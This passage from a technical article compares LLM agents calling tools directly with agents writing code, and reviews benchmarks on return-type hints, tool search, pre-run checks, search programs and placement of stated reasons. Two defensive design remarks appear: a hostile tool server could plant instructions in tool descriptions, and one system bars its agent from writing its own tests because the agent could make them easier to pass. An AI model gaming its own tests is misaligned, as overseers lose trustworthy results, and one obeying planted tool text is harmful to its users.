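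Three open-weight models attempted 119 test tasks, with reasoning switched off. With direct calls, a model had all 42 tool descriptions from the start. With code, it had one function to search for wrappers and another to run a program, up to three times per task. Rai ran the code version twice, once with return-shape hints and once with wrappers that gave the return type only as `dict | list`.

| Model | Direct calls | Code, no hints | Code, with hints |
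| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 86.6% | 66.4% | 89.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 36.1% | 16.0% | 55.5% |

Without hints, code did much worse than direct calls for Gemma and Nemotron. With hints, it did better than direct calls for all three models, though Gemma's gain in success was only 2.5 points and not statistically significant. A developer who had tested Gemma or Nemotron with the bare wrappers would have concluded that the model was bad at writing code.

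Qwen succeeded almost as often without the hints, but they still reduced its token use by about 1,600 per task. They reduced Gemma's by about 4,400 and Nemotron's by about 6,100. Without hints, the models probably used those extra tokens to inspect results and repair crashes.

The code version also let models search for tools, so comparing it with direct calls doesn't show the effect of code alone. Rai's other runs help separate the two effects. In these runs, a small model first picked a few tools for each task, and the main model then used them through either direct calls or code. Success rates were higher with code for Qwen (98.3 against 82.4 percent), Gemma (93.3 against 86.6) and Nemotron (67.2 against 56.3). The code runs could fall back on direct calls after a failure, which gave them a small additional advantage.

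#### The utility score

Rai's main measure was a utility score that combines success with cost and speed:

*U* = success − 0.01 × (tokens ÷ 1,000) − 0.002 × seconds

Each task counts as 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Using a thousand more tokens or five more seconds per task lowers the average score as much as losing one percentage point of success. The hints raised the average score by 0.30 for Gemma and 0.48 for Nemotron.

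A higher utility score can reflect lower token use rather than greater ability. Nemotron's utility rose by 0.86 when it switched from direct calls to code with hints, but about 0.67 of that came from using 67,000 fewer tokens per task and only 0.19 from solving more tasks. Rai repeated the comparison with four other sets of weights for the utility score. Code still scored higher than direct calls for Qwen and Nemotron in all four, but fell behind for Gemma when each second counted ten times as much, because a few of Gemma's programs ran for a very long time.

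#### What was planned in advance

Rai *pre-registered* the 12 main comparisons, committing to the tasks, models, measure and statistical methods in a written plan before running the test. This prevents a researcher from trying many analyses and reporting the one that looks best. Rai also kept the test tasks sealed until the software was final.

The test of hints wasn't among the 12. Rai noticed the effect on practice tasks and wrote the plan to repeat it on the sealed tasks only after seeing the main results. The repeat closely matched the practice runs, where Gemma had also scored 66.4 percent without hints and Nemotron 18.5 percent, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance or selective reporting.

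#### Why 119 tasks count for less

The 119 tasks came from only 21 templates. If a model misinterprets one template, it will probably fail most of the tasks built from that template, so those failures amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

Rai estimated the uncertainty by *bootstrapping*, which here meant randomly resampling the results, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the difference 10,000 times. The pre-registered version resampled individual tasks, while a second version resampled whole template families, which keeps related tasks together and gives wider, more realistic margins of error. With the second version, two of the six results that had been significant no longer were.

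The hints still had an effect under this stricter analysis. The 95 percent interval for the gain in success ran from 12 to 36 points for Gemma and from 19 to 57 points for Nemotron. For Qwen, it ran from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 8.

#### A model that chooses the tools

Rai originally hypothesized that code would work even better if a small model chose the tools first, but the results didn't confirm this. Over 238 tasks, adding this step changed utility by −0.03 for Qwen, +0.10 for Gemma and +0.11 for Nemotron, and none of the differences was significant. The success rate rose from 87.8 to 94.5 percent for Gemma and from 52.9 to 67.6 percent for Nemotron, so the step may help models that write weaker code. Rai had estimated that it would take about 300 tasks to detect smaller differences. For Qwen, which had little room to improve, the step mainly added more than a second per task.

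#### Hints written by hand

Rai wrote the hints by hand and adjusted them on practice tasks in the same simulated company. The hints were probably more accurate and relevant than the descriptions on a typical server. The experiment shows that models need the information, but it doesn't show how much they would gain from automatically generated hints. The tools also responded instantly, and the test tasks used the same templates as the practice tasks.

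### Where the hints can come from

The obvious source of type information is a schema, a formal description of a record's fields and their types. ngrok's *Use MCP Gateway with Code Mode* shows developers how to generate typed wrappers from the schemas that tool servers publish. The wrappers have useful return types only if the server has published an output schema. For other tools, Rai suggests inferring the return type from recorded results, but did not test this.

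*How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) tested schemas that software had generated from real results. Fifteen models wrote Python to extract the answers to 1,298 questions from the data of six online services, including hotel bookings and company filings. Adding a schema raised accuracy for 14 of the 15 models, including GPT-4o (from 70.3 to 75.1 percent) and Claude Sonnet 4 (from 62.4 to 74.3 percent).

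These gains are smaller than those Rai found for Gemma and Nemotron, but the models in this test could already see the whole result in the prompt. When Kate and colleagues removed the result and left only the schema, accuracy fell. It partly recovered when they included a shortened result with one entry from each list.

The sample helps because a schema usually gives a field's type without showing what its values look like. In one service, the price was a string that began with "USD", so a program that tried to convert it directly to a number would crash. This is why the full wrapper above includes a sample date. Field names can also be ambiguous. One hotel service had `name`, `room_name` and `name_without_policy` in the same record, with different contents, and only a written explanation can make clear which to use.

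Shortening tool descriptions to save tokens can make generated code fail more often. In *RubricRefine*, LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026) removed the last quarter of every tool description but left the function signatures intact. GPT-4o's success rate at writing programs fell from 71.3 to 37.7 percent. Removing three quarters lowered it only to 35.2 percent, so most of what the model needed was in the last quarter. Programmers often describe the return value last, which may explain the drop, but the experiment didn't test individual parts of the descriptions.

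### Loading tool descriptions on demand

Full wrappers make long tool lists longer. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the definitions from a typical set of five servers take about 55,000 tokens before the model does any work. An agent can instead start with a search function and load only the few descriptions it needs, which Anthropic says typically saves over 85 percent of those tokens. In one coding agent, described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), the same approach cut the share of the context used at startup from 40 percent to under 5 percent.

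*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found several versions of this design. Claude Code has 43 tools but loads only a core group at the start, and the model finds the others by keyword. Codex ranks tool descriptions with a standard text-search formula. Hermes uses search only when the descriptions from outside servers and plugins would fill more than a tenth of the context.

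The tool index in the agent software OpenClaw can include a short hint about a tool's output, and the program can request the full schema if the hint isn't enough. Remote servers can't add hints to this index because a hostile server could put instructions to the model in its tool descriptions.

Searching costs at least one extra turn, so it doesn't always save tokens. *Skill Blocks* (2026) gives a formula for the related case of loading instructions on demand, which also fits tool descriptions:

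saving ≈ Σ(1 − *pᵢ*)*sᵢ* − [(*r* − 1)*B* + *rT*]

Here *sᵢ* is the length of description *i* and *pᵢ* is the probability that the task needs it, so the sum is the text the model avoids reading. *B* is the text it reads on every turn, *r* is the number of turns including the search, and *T* is the length of the search tool's definition.

If an agent has 40 tool descriptions of 300 tokens each and a 5 percent chance of needing any one of them, loading them on demand avoids 11,400 tokens. If *B* is 6,000, *T* is 500 and the search adds one turn, searching uses 7,000 tokens, for a net saving of 4,400. With 20 descriptions, searching would use 1,300 more tokens than it avoids. The formula assumes that the agent would otherwise take a single turn. An agent that takes many turns anyway would reread the unused descriptions on each turn, so searching would start to save tokens with fewer descriptions.

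The evidence that searching improves accuracy is weaker. Anthropic warns that Claude gets significantly worse at picking the right tool when it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from. In an engineering post, Anthropic reports that tool search raised scores on an internal test from 49 to 74 percent for Opus 4 and from 79.5 to 88.1 percent for Opus 4.5. The newer model gained much less, and Patel and colleagues found that many of the models they tested did about as well with 128 tools as with only the relevant ones. Apart from their cost, long lists may be less of a problem for current models.

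Thousands of tools are too many to load at once. In a small test with ten tasks for each number of tools, Rai found that direct calls used about 148,000 tokens per task with 200 tools and exceeded Qwen's context limit with 2,000. When the model searched for wrappers and wrote code instead, it used about 7,800 tokens per task with 200 tools and solved all ten tasks. With 2,000 tools, it used about 11,900 tokens per task and solved nine.

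An agent can also fail to find a tool that exists. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) tested agents that had to search among 511 tools. Claude Opus 4.5 found 87.9 percent of the tools used in a reference solution, while GLM 4.6V found 70.4 percent. An agent could sometimes solve a task with different tools, so missing a reference tool didn't always mean failing the task. A Claude Sonnet model found almost as many reference tools as Opus 4.5, yet their success rates differed by about 15 points, so for strong models, using the tools was harder than finding them.

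### Checking a program before it runs

A program may send messages or change data before it reaches a faulty line, so developers have a reason to check it before running it. Python won't run a program with broken syntax, such as the stray line breaks that some OpenAI models wrote. But it doesn't check types in advance, so a program can update a customer's account on line 3 and crash with a type error on line 4.

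A type checker reads the program and compares each use of a value with its declared type. ngrok recommends using one with typed wrappers. With the full wrapper above, a checker would reject `hits[0]`, because `SearchPage` is a record without a key named 0. With the bare wrapper, it would accept `hits[0]`, because the return type allows a list. It would accept `len(hits)` with either wrapper, because `len` works on both records and lists.

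*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built around this kind of check. The model writes in Scala, a language with strict types, and a compiler checks each program before any of it runs. In one example, the program would subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and then return a sentence instead of the required number. The compiler rejects the whole program, so the balance stays at 100, and sends the error to the model for another attempt.

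The compiler rejected 8.6 percent of the programs that DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote for research questions and 22.4 percent of those it wrote for retail customer service. Without the check, these programs might have failed partway through. But the type-checked agent solved 76.0 percent of 392 customer-service tasks, while a standard agent using direct calls solved 90.0 percent. Zhao and colleagues describe this as on par, though a 14-point gap is large. They didn't run the same agent with the check turned off, so it's unclear whether the type check, the use of Scala or programming in general caused the gap.

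LeVine and colleagues tested a simpler checker that compares each call with the documented function signature. Four OpenAI models each wrote one program for each of 48 tasks that needed several tools. When the models could repair the problems the checker found, their success rate rose from 64–67 percent to 70–73 percent. But when the researchers used the checker's score to pick the best of five programs, the success rate fell to 54–57 percent. A program can call every function correctly and still pass the wrong value, so a perfect score was weak evidence that the program would work.

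Their own method uses a language model to check the program before it runs. The model reads the task and the tool descriptions, writes a list of requirements, checks the program against them and requests repairs. Average success across seven models rose from 62 to 86 percent. Running the program and repairing it after errors reached only 74 percent, because most of the faulty programs ran to the end without an error.

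With GPT-4.1, the method took 30 seconds per task, compared with 1.7 seconds for writing the program once, and it slightly lowered scores on a benchmark that consists mostly of single calls. The four OpenAI models gained most on travel planning, possibly in part because the checker's fixed instructions include worked examples for a hotel-booking function. An agent with unfamiliar tools might benefit less.

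All these checks depend on accurate documentation. When LeVine and colleagues replaced the documented parameter names with wrong ones, GPT-4o still succeeded 60.0 percent of the time without checking, often by working out the correct usage. With checking, its success rate was 42.1 percent, because the checker made it change correct calls to match the wrong documentation. The researchers suggest comparing the documentation with the tool's actual code before relying on such a check, but they haven't tested this.

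Some mistakes only show up in the output. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an agent system for research groups, gives the example of a plotting script that passes every check on its code but reads the wrong column of a table. The system runs its Python programs in a sandbox to catch more errors and allows up to three repair attempts, but stops early if the same error comes back. It doesn't let the agent write its own tests, since the agent could pass them by making them easier.

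## Calling search from inside a program

Even with the full wrapper for `web_search`, a model can't predict the text of the snippets. The useful part of a search result is usually a sentence that its author could have worded in dozens of ways, and code that matches only one wording will miss the others.

A search also often needs a name or a date from the previous results. Printing every page for the model to read would avoid mistakes in the code, but it would produce a lot of text. A single research question can require 50 or more page fetches, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API* (Li, 2026).

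### Batch, filter or stop to read

When a model decides to search, it has three options for each program. It can run several queries together, which works if they can all be written in advance. It can keep only the results that match a rule. Or it can print the results and stop, so that it reads them before writing anything else.

*OpenSaC* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that mixed these options. Its Python library gives coding agents such as Codex functions for searching, fetching pages and ranking results. The task asked for six monthly labor measures in Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana and Mississippi from January to June 2024. Codex first ran a batch of searches for the right statistical series. After examining the sources, it wrote code that fetched data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Federal Reserve's economic database and extracted the monthly figures, producing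 a table of 24 rows. Codex had to read the sources to choose them, but the later code could handle many steps at once because these sources return records with fixed fields.

Filters work best on properties a program can test exactly, such as a repeated address, but filtering by meaning is riskier. Imankulov, a developer, had a smolagents agent build a news reader and found that its keyword filter had labeled an article about "Trusted Computing" with the programming language Rust because "Trusted" contains the letters "rust". The agent had written the filter in advance, so it never compared the labels with the articles.

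### One blind program and two short ones

Suppose a user asks where the designer of the Harrow Street footbridge, an invented bridge, went to university. A model that commits to both steps in advance might write this:

```python
pages = web_search("Harrow Street footbridge designer")["results"]
hits = [p for p in pages if "designed by" in p["snippet"]]
name = hits[0]["snippet"].split("designed by ")[1].split(",")[0]
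for p in web_search(f"{name} university degree")["results"]:
    print(p["snippet"])
```

The first search returns five pages, two of which matter here:

| Page | Snippet | Filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| City council | "Ana Petrov's design for the footbridge won the 2019 competition." | Discards it |
| Local newspaper | "The café beside the footbridge, designed by Tom Reed, opens on Monday." | Keeps it |

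The council's page names the right person but doesn't contain the words "designed by". The newspaper's page does, but there they refer to Reed, who designed the café. The program then searches for Reed and prints a snippet about his architecture degree from Leeds. Every line has run without an error, the output looks as expected, and nothing in the model's context mentions Petrov or the café, so the model will probably answer "Leeds".

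Neither a return-shape hint nor a type checker would catch this, because the program used the record correctly. If none of the snippets had contained the phrase, `hits[0]` would at least have raised an error.

With two short programs, the first one only searches and prints:

```python
for p in web_search("Harrow Street footbridge designer")["results"]:
    print(p["title"], "|", p["snippet"])
```

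The model reads the five snippets, sees that Petrov won the competition and that Reed designed a café, and writes the second program:

```python
for q in ["Ana Petrov university degree",
          "Ana Petrov Harrow Street footbridge built"]:
    for p in web_search(q)["results"]:
        print(q, "|", p["title"], "|", p["snippet"])
```

These two queries can share a program because neither depends on the other. The second checks whether the city built the winning design. This takes one more model turn than the blind program and adds a few hundred tokens of snippets.

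### Prompt rules for search

In the default prompt for smolagents, reproduced in full in its guide *Building good agents*, Hugging Face instructs the model not to chain too many calls in one block of code, "especially when the output format is unpredictable" (rule 4). For example, the model should not run a search and make another call that depends on its output in the same block. It should print the results first and use them in the next block, so that it sees them before writing code that depends on them.

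The prompt also includes worked examples. In one, the model compares the populations of Guangzhou and Shanghai by running both searches in one loop and printing the results. One result is a list containing a full sentence, and the other is the short text "26 million (2019)". A program written for either form could easily fail on the other, but the model can read both. In another example, the first query for an interview with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam finds nothing. The model reads this, tries a broader query and gets six pages.

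Hugging Face justifies the rule by the unpredictable format of the output, which a good wrapper can fix, but the footbridge program failed even though the format was known. *Programmatic Search Agents* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that covers this case. Its agent has separate functions for retrieving documents, filtering them, ranking them, extracting passages and removing duplicates, and it may chain these freely in one program. But the agent is prompted to search for facts that depend on a candidate only after it has seen the candidate. It could therefore retrieve, rank and extract passages about the footbridge in one program, but would have to stop before looking up anyone's degree. For search tools with documented output, this rule is more useful because it requires a stop only where the model has to make a judgment.

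Under the same prompt, the agent should print only a selection of what it has found, but include the complete source notes it needs for any point that is still open. It should not replace the source text with unsupported summaries.

### Keeping the text a filter drops

Search systems drop text before a model sees it even when the model writes no code. Qian and colleagues measured how often this happened to an agent that could only write queries, which a fixed pipeline then processed. Across 92 questions, they identified 370 passages that the pipeline had considered and that supported the answer or one of the question's conditions. The agent saw 41.4 percent of these passages immediately and 15.9 percent later, but never saw the other 42.7 percent.

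To test whether the missing passages mattered, the researchers replayed 55 runs up to the first omission and substituted a supporting passage from the same web page. In the 30 runs where the original response had contained no supporting passage, the substitution raised the success rate from 63.3 to 80.0 percent and cut the average number of further search turns from 10.7 to 3.9. In the other 25, where the agent had already received some support, the success rate was 88 percent with or without the substitution.

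The reduction in searches is more convincing than the gain in success. The researchers combined two batches of tasks after looking at both. The whole gain in success came from the 19 relevant tasks in the first batch. The 11 relevant tasks in the second needed fewer searches but had the same success rate.

Code can lose passages in the same way, but it can also store what it doesn't print. In Qian and colleagues' system, variables persist from one program to the next. During a question about a World War I battle, one program gathered 20 passages, then printed short entries for all of them and detailed notes for four. Without searching again, the next program filtered the stored passages by title and extracted details about General Alexander Godley that the first program hadn't printed.

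*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which short snippets go straight into the model's context and the full results go into local files, which the agent can open if a snippet looks promising. Saving results matters more in a sandbox like OpenAI's, which keeps nothing between programs, so a developer would have to provide a tool for it. Even without storage, the footbridge program could have printed the titles of the pages it discarded.

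Showing the model only a selection of the stored text doesn't seem to hurt accuracy. Qian and colleagues ran GLM-5.3-Flash on 128 tasks twice, once showing it only what its programs selected and once adding every extracted passage with its complete notes. Selection reduced the returned text by 37.2 percent. The success rate was 3.9 percentage points higher with selection, but that is a difference of five tasks and could be chance.

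### Anthropic's test of filtered search

In February 2026, Anthropic used two benchmarks to test web search with and without code that filters the results. BrowseComp, from OpenAI, has 1,266 questions, each with a single answer that is deliberately hard to find online. DeepSearchQA has 900 questions, many of which ask for a complete list. One example in *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) is to find every country with between 1 and 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunization rate of at least 85 percent, according to World Bank data for 2023.

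DeepSearchQA's main score balances two things. Precision, *P*, is the share of the agent's answers that are correct, and recall, *R*, is the share of the correct answers that the agent found:

*F*₁ = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

If an agent lists five countries, including three of the four correct ones, its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 score is 0.67. Guessing extra countries lowers precision, and stopping early lowers recall.

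Gupta and colleagues describe each task as a chain in which every step depends on the one before, but only some of their examples work this way. One narrows a list of cities by house price, then green space, then employment. The three conditions in the vaccination question can be checked in any order, or all at once by a program with the right tables, so the benchmark includes work that suits code well. The benchmark grades only the final list, so readers can't tell from a low score whether the agent never found a page or found it and filtered it out.

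| Benchmark | Model | Without filtering | With filtering | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp (accuracy) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 46.6% | 13.3 |
| BrowseComp (accuracy) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 61.6% | 16.3 |
| DeepSearchQA (F1) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 59.4% | 6.8 |
| DeepSearchQA (F1) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.8% | 77.3% | 7.5 |

Anthropic summarizes these results as an average improvement of 11 percent with 24 percent fewer input tokens. The 11 percent figure matches the average gain in percentage points. The average gain relative to the scores without filtering is about 25 percent.

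Using fewer input tokens didn't always lower the cost. When Anthropic weighted the tokens by price, the total fell for Sonnet 4.6 on both benchmarks but rose for Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't say by how much it rose, but notes that the cost depends on how much code the model writes. Providers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens.

Anthropic sells both the models and the search tools, and it published these results without margins of error. Given the size of the benchmarks, the gains are probably too large to be due to chance. It is unclear whether they would carry over to other models and search software.

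### Tests by other groups

Perplexity, an AI search company, proposed in June 2026 that agents write programs to combine the separate stages of a search, an approach it called Search as Code. Qian and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both built on the idea. Each group tested its own design, so neither evaluation was independent, but both groups compared their designs with other interfaces using the same models.

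Qian and colleagues compared three agents. The first wrote queries for a fixed pipeline. The second called each stage of the search as a separate tool, and the third combined the stages in short programs. All three used the same search components and could take up to 50 turns. The table gives their success rates on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 questions for which agents search a fixed collection of web pages instead of the live web.

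| Model | Queries | Separate tools | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 54.9% | 57.7% | 62.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 44.9% | 47.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 33.4% | 23.3% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 48.7% | 52.9% | 52.4% |
| Hunyuan-4-Preview | 57.6% | 59.7% | 63.1% |
| Average | 47.9% | 48.1% | 55.5% |

Code beat plain queries for every model. It also beat separate tools by an average of 7.3 points, but by only 2.9 when Qwen was excluded. With separate tools, Qwen retrieved more of the relevant documents than it did with queries or code, but answered the fewest questions correctly. It may have run out of turns, since each new search took at least three turns to retrieve, rank and extract. The differences were smaller on a second benchmark of 300 questions, where queries averaged 77.5 percent, separate tools 79.7 and code 81.5.

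Code also left the least text in the context at the end of a task, about a third less than queries did on BrowseComp-Plus. This figure counts only the tokens in the last model call, so it doesn't measure cost.

The advantage of code depended on having enough turns. With ten turns, Qwen answered 35.2 percent of a subset of 128 questions correctly using code and 39.1 percent using queries, a difference within the margin of error. With 30 to 50 turns, code led by 12 to 13 percentage points. Across all the turn limits, 27 of the 640 runs with code failed to execute properly, compared with one of 640 with queries.

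Liu and colleagues tested Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna on the live web. One version used Codex's built-in search, and the other used the researchers' library, along with instructions for writing search programs. They excluded tasks for which either version had encountered the benchmark's answers online.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Built-in search | Search in code | Change in time | Change in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
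| BrowseComp (accuracy) | 169 | 82.3% | 85.2% | −30.3% | −37.8% |
| WideSearch (F1 for table rows) | 166 | 60.6% | 59.8% | −29.5% | −13.8% |

In WideSearch, agents collect information into tables, like the one for labor statistics. Neither difference in quality is convincing. On BrowseComp, the code version answered 14 questions that the built-in search version missed, and the built-in version answered nine that the code version missed. With one run per task, that split could easily be chance. The savings in time and tokens are clearer, although the two versions also used different search software. The recorded cost fell by 36.4 percent on BrowseComp and 12.6 percent on WideSearch, but those figures exclude search providers' charges.

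### How much the other settings matter

Opus 4.6 scored 61.6 percent on BrowseComp in Anthropic's filtering test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model reports a best score of 83.7 percent for a single agent and 86.6 percent for a group of agents working together. The 22-point gap between the two single-agent results is larger than the 16 points that filtering added. A difference between one company's score with code and another's without it could therefore easily reflect other settings rather than the use of code.

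A small comparison in *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 11.7 points higher overall in one research system than in another on the same 24 cases.

Li's guide lists the settings that Anthropic uses for its published scores. Some control how much work the model does, but several prevent failures that are mostly unrelated to its ability to search.

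| Setting | What it prevents |
| --- | --- |
| The model can search and fetch pages only from code, and the page text stays in the sandbox | Dozens of full pages filling the context |
| Highest effort level and a budget of 3 million tokens | The model giving up early |
| A tool description that states the sandbox's time limit | One long loop of searches timing out |
| Custom instructions for summarizing a long run | The summary losing the original question |
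| The same grading model for every model under test | Scores that aren't comparable |

The summaries are necessary because a long run can exceed the context window. In the guide's setup, a separate model call condenses the history once it reaches 200,000 tokens, and the agent continues from the summary. With the default instructions, the summary may describe what the agent has found but omit what the user asked. According to Li, the agent then often asks the user to repeat the question, and that response scores zero.

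Li reports that the full configuration reproduces Anthropic's published scores, but doesn't give a score for any setting on its own. The worked run covers only three easy questions, all of which the model answered correctly. The guide therefore explains how a test can go wrong without showing how much each mistake lowers the score.

Rate limits are the hardest of these problems to notice. When an agent exceeds its search limit, the error appears inside the tool's result, but the request to the model still counts as successful. Claude usually retries the search inside its program. If the retries fail, a full benchmark run can end with a low score and no reported errors, so Li advises developers to check the transcripts for rate-limit messages and run fewer questions at once.

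## Where to put the stated reason

Before the first footbridge search, a model might write, "I need the designer's name before I can look up a degree." A developer who wants a reason like this with every action can ask the model to put it in any one of five places.

| Place | What the model writes | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free text before the code | A sentence, then the program | The software has to find where the program starts |
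| Comment in the code | `# Find the designer first` | A JSON schema can't require it |
| Required field ahead of the code | `{"thoughts": "...", "code": "..."}` | The model has to encode the program as a JSON string |
| Parameter of the tool | `web_search(reason="...", query="...")` | The model writes a reason for every call in the code |
| Separate "think" tool | `think("...")`, then the next action | The call can cost an extra turn |

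KodeAgent, a Python library for building agents, puts the stated reason in a required field. Its prompt tells the model to give a `thought` at every step, followed by either code or a final answer. Some of the prompt's worked examples also have comments inside the code, so a design can combine the field with comments.

In one of KodeAgent's examples, the task is to add the numbers from 1 to 100. The model first writes a thought that it will use a loop, but the loop it writes stops at 99. It identifies the mistake only after reading the result, 4950. The thought includes the method but not the loop's limits, so writing it first doesn't prevent the mistake.

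A comment on the first line also comes before the code, so it can do the same job as a thought field. Hugging Face's example of a plain code action starts with a comment explaining that one model call can cover three cities. An agent without a thought field may therefore already be giving reasons, which makes it harder to measure what the field adds.

A think tool accepts text and does nothing with it, so any effect comes from the text the model writes. It can give the model a place to reason between direct tool calls. Inside a program, it works like a comment because the model writes the text before the program runs.

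### Why the reason has to come first

A language model writes from left to right, and each token depends on everything before it. If the reason comes first, the probability that the model writes a particular reason and then a particular set of arguments (the inputs to the tool) is:

*P*(reason | context) × *P*(arguments | context, reason)

The vertical bar means "given". *Think-Augmented Function Calling* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses this equation to explain why a reason should improve a tool call. The second factor includes the reason, so a different reason can lead to different arguments. For example, after writing that it needs the designer's name, the model may be more likely to search for the designer alone than to add the university to the same query.

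If the arguments come first, the equation becomes:

*P*(arguments | context) × *P*(reason | context, arguments)

When the reason comes after the arguments, it can explain them but not affect them, because the model has already chosen them. The reason can still influence later actions, because it stays in the context. The instruction to give a reason is also in the context, so it could slightly affect the arguments even when the reason comes last.

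Many current models reason in a hidden scratchpad before they write visible output. That reasoning can shape the arguments regardless of the order of the visible fields, so the order probably matters most for models that have no scratchpad or have it switched off.

In a wrapper, `web_search(reason, query)` is therefore better than `web_search(query, reason)`. But the order that matters is the one the model writes, and Python accepts named arguments in any order, so the model can still put the query first.

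Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to join the last letters of four names and return a reason and an answer. In JSON mode, which makes the output valid JSON, every response had the two in the wrong order, with the answer first. The model did much worse than when the prompt asked for JSON without that setting. *Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024) found that models could answer the same multiple-choice question differently depending on whether the prompt asked for the answer or the reasoning first.

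Software can reverse the order without the developer noticing. Castillo (2024), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a schema with `reasoning` followed by `answer`, and its scores dropped by more than ten points. Google's Python library had sorted the fields alphabetically, which put the answer first. It also sorted the fields in all 100 randomly generated schemas that Castillo tried. Renaming `answer` to `solution` restored the intended order and removed the drop.

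Tam and colleagues reported that Gemini with an enforced schema solved 47.8 percent of grade-school math problems and 0.7 percent of the last-letter puzzles. Castillo got 93.0 and 81.3 percent, but also improved the prompts, so the order of the fields doesn't explain the whole difference.

A newer version of Google's library seems to have fixed the sorting. But Castillo found no way to control the order of arguments in Gemini's function calls, and a `reason` parameter would be one of those arguments. Other software may have similar problems. PyData Global's *Let Me Structure Freely?* (2025), the abstract of a talk about Khan Academy's AI tutor, traces many problems with structured output to the order of entries in Python dictionaries, and says frameworks handle structured responses differently from one another.

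Alphabetical sorting would put `code` before `thoughts` and `query` before `reason`, reversing the intended order in both designs. The schema may still look correct, but a developer can catch the problem by reading the model's raw output.

### One reason for fifty calls

A reason for each call makes sense when the model chooses each call separately. In a program, one line can make many calls:

```python
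for town in towns:  # fifty names
    page = web_search(reason="Find the latest official population",
                      query=f"{town} population 2026")
    pages.append(page)
```

All fifty searches in the log will have the same reason, because the model wrote it once, before any search had run. If the twelfth search returns a page about a different town with the same name, the reason logged for the thirteenth will not change.

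The model could insert the town's name into the reason, which would make the fifty strings different without adding any reasoning. The program could also choose a string, such as "Retrying because the last search found nothing", based on a result. But the model would have written both the string and the rule for choosing it before the program ran.

This analysis follows from how programs run, not from an experiment. If it is right, a count of logged reasons can greatly overstate how many decisions the model made. With fifty direct calls in parallel, the model would at least write each reason separately, although it still wouldn't have seen any results. For a program, it would be more accurate to record one reason and list the fifty calls under it. The model can give a reason that takes a result into account only after it has read that result.

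### Hugging Face's structured agent

Hugging Face compared its thoughts-and-code agent with its ordinary code agent on four benchmarks covering math, factual questions and research tasks. For most capable models, the thoughts-and-code agent scored 2 to 7 percentage points higher on average. Small models often did worse with it, though Hugging Face gives only an example of this and no figure. When asked for the height of the Eiffel Tower, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote a search call followed by a stray quotation mark and comma, which crashed the program. Hugging Face recommends the format for models with at least 32 billion parameters.

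Hugging Face attributes the improvement partly to reliable parsing. The ordinary agent writes its program as a marked block within free text, and the software sometimes fails to extract it. Of 15,724 runs, 2.4 percent had a parsing error on the first call. Those runs succeeded 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 51.3 percent for the others. The gap is 9.0 percentage points, or 21.3 percent in relative terms, which is the figure Hugging Face gives.

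These errors are too rare to explain the gain. If fixing them had raised the affected runs to the success rate of the others, the overall rate would have risen by about 0.2 points:

0.024 × (51.3 − 42.3) ≈ 0.2

Even if every affected run had succeeded, the rise would have been 1.4 points, below the 2 to 7 points that Hugging Face reports. Parsing could matter more than this calculation suggests, because the count leaves out errors after the first call and some models may have made far more errors than average.

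The link between errors and failure is also only a correlation, since a hard task or a weak model could cause both. Runs with a parsing error on the first call took 4.63 steps on average, compared with 3.18 for the others, but harder tasks would also take more steps.

Hugging Face's other explanation is that the required field makes the model reason before acting. But the ordinary agent is also asked to write its thoughts before code, so the experiment compares requesting a thought with requiring one. A structured agent without a thoughts field would help separate the effect of the reason from the effect of the format, but the experiment didn't include one.

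### A reason among the tool's inputs

Wei and colleagues put the reason inside the tool call. They added a `think` parameter to each function, and their software removed it before running the tool. The model could also give separate reasons for complex inputs. In a database query, for example, it could explain its choice of table separately from its choice of filter.

Seven models were tested on ToolBench, a benchmark with more than 16,000 real web services. A model passed a task by completing it within ten tool calls. Average pass rates rose by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points. The smallest gain was for GPT-4o, from 57.5 to 59.2 percent, and the largest was for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, from 28.7 to 31.2 percent. Across individual types of task, the gains ranged from 1.5 to 2.7 points.

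Three features of the experiment make these gains hard to interpret:

- Both versions ran inside ReAct, which already has the model write a thought before each action. The gains therefore show the effect of adding a second reason.
- The `think` parameter was optional, and Wei and colleagues don't report how often the models used it. Their equation assumes that the model writes it before the other inputs, but adding a parameter doesn't guarantee that.
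- They refined the parameter's description over five rounds of feedback from practice tasks and describe no similar tuning for the baseline. A developer who adds a plain `reason` parameter might gain less.

Wei and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare the inputs that each model wrote with and without the parameter. It preferred the inputs written with the parameter 69.6 percent of the time and the others 18.2 percent of the time. This gap is much larger than the gap in pass rates, perhaps because a judge can prefer one set of inputs even when both would work.

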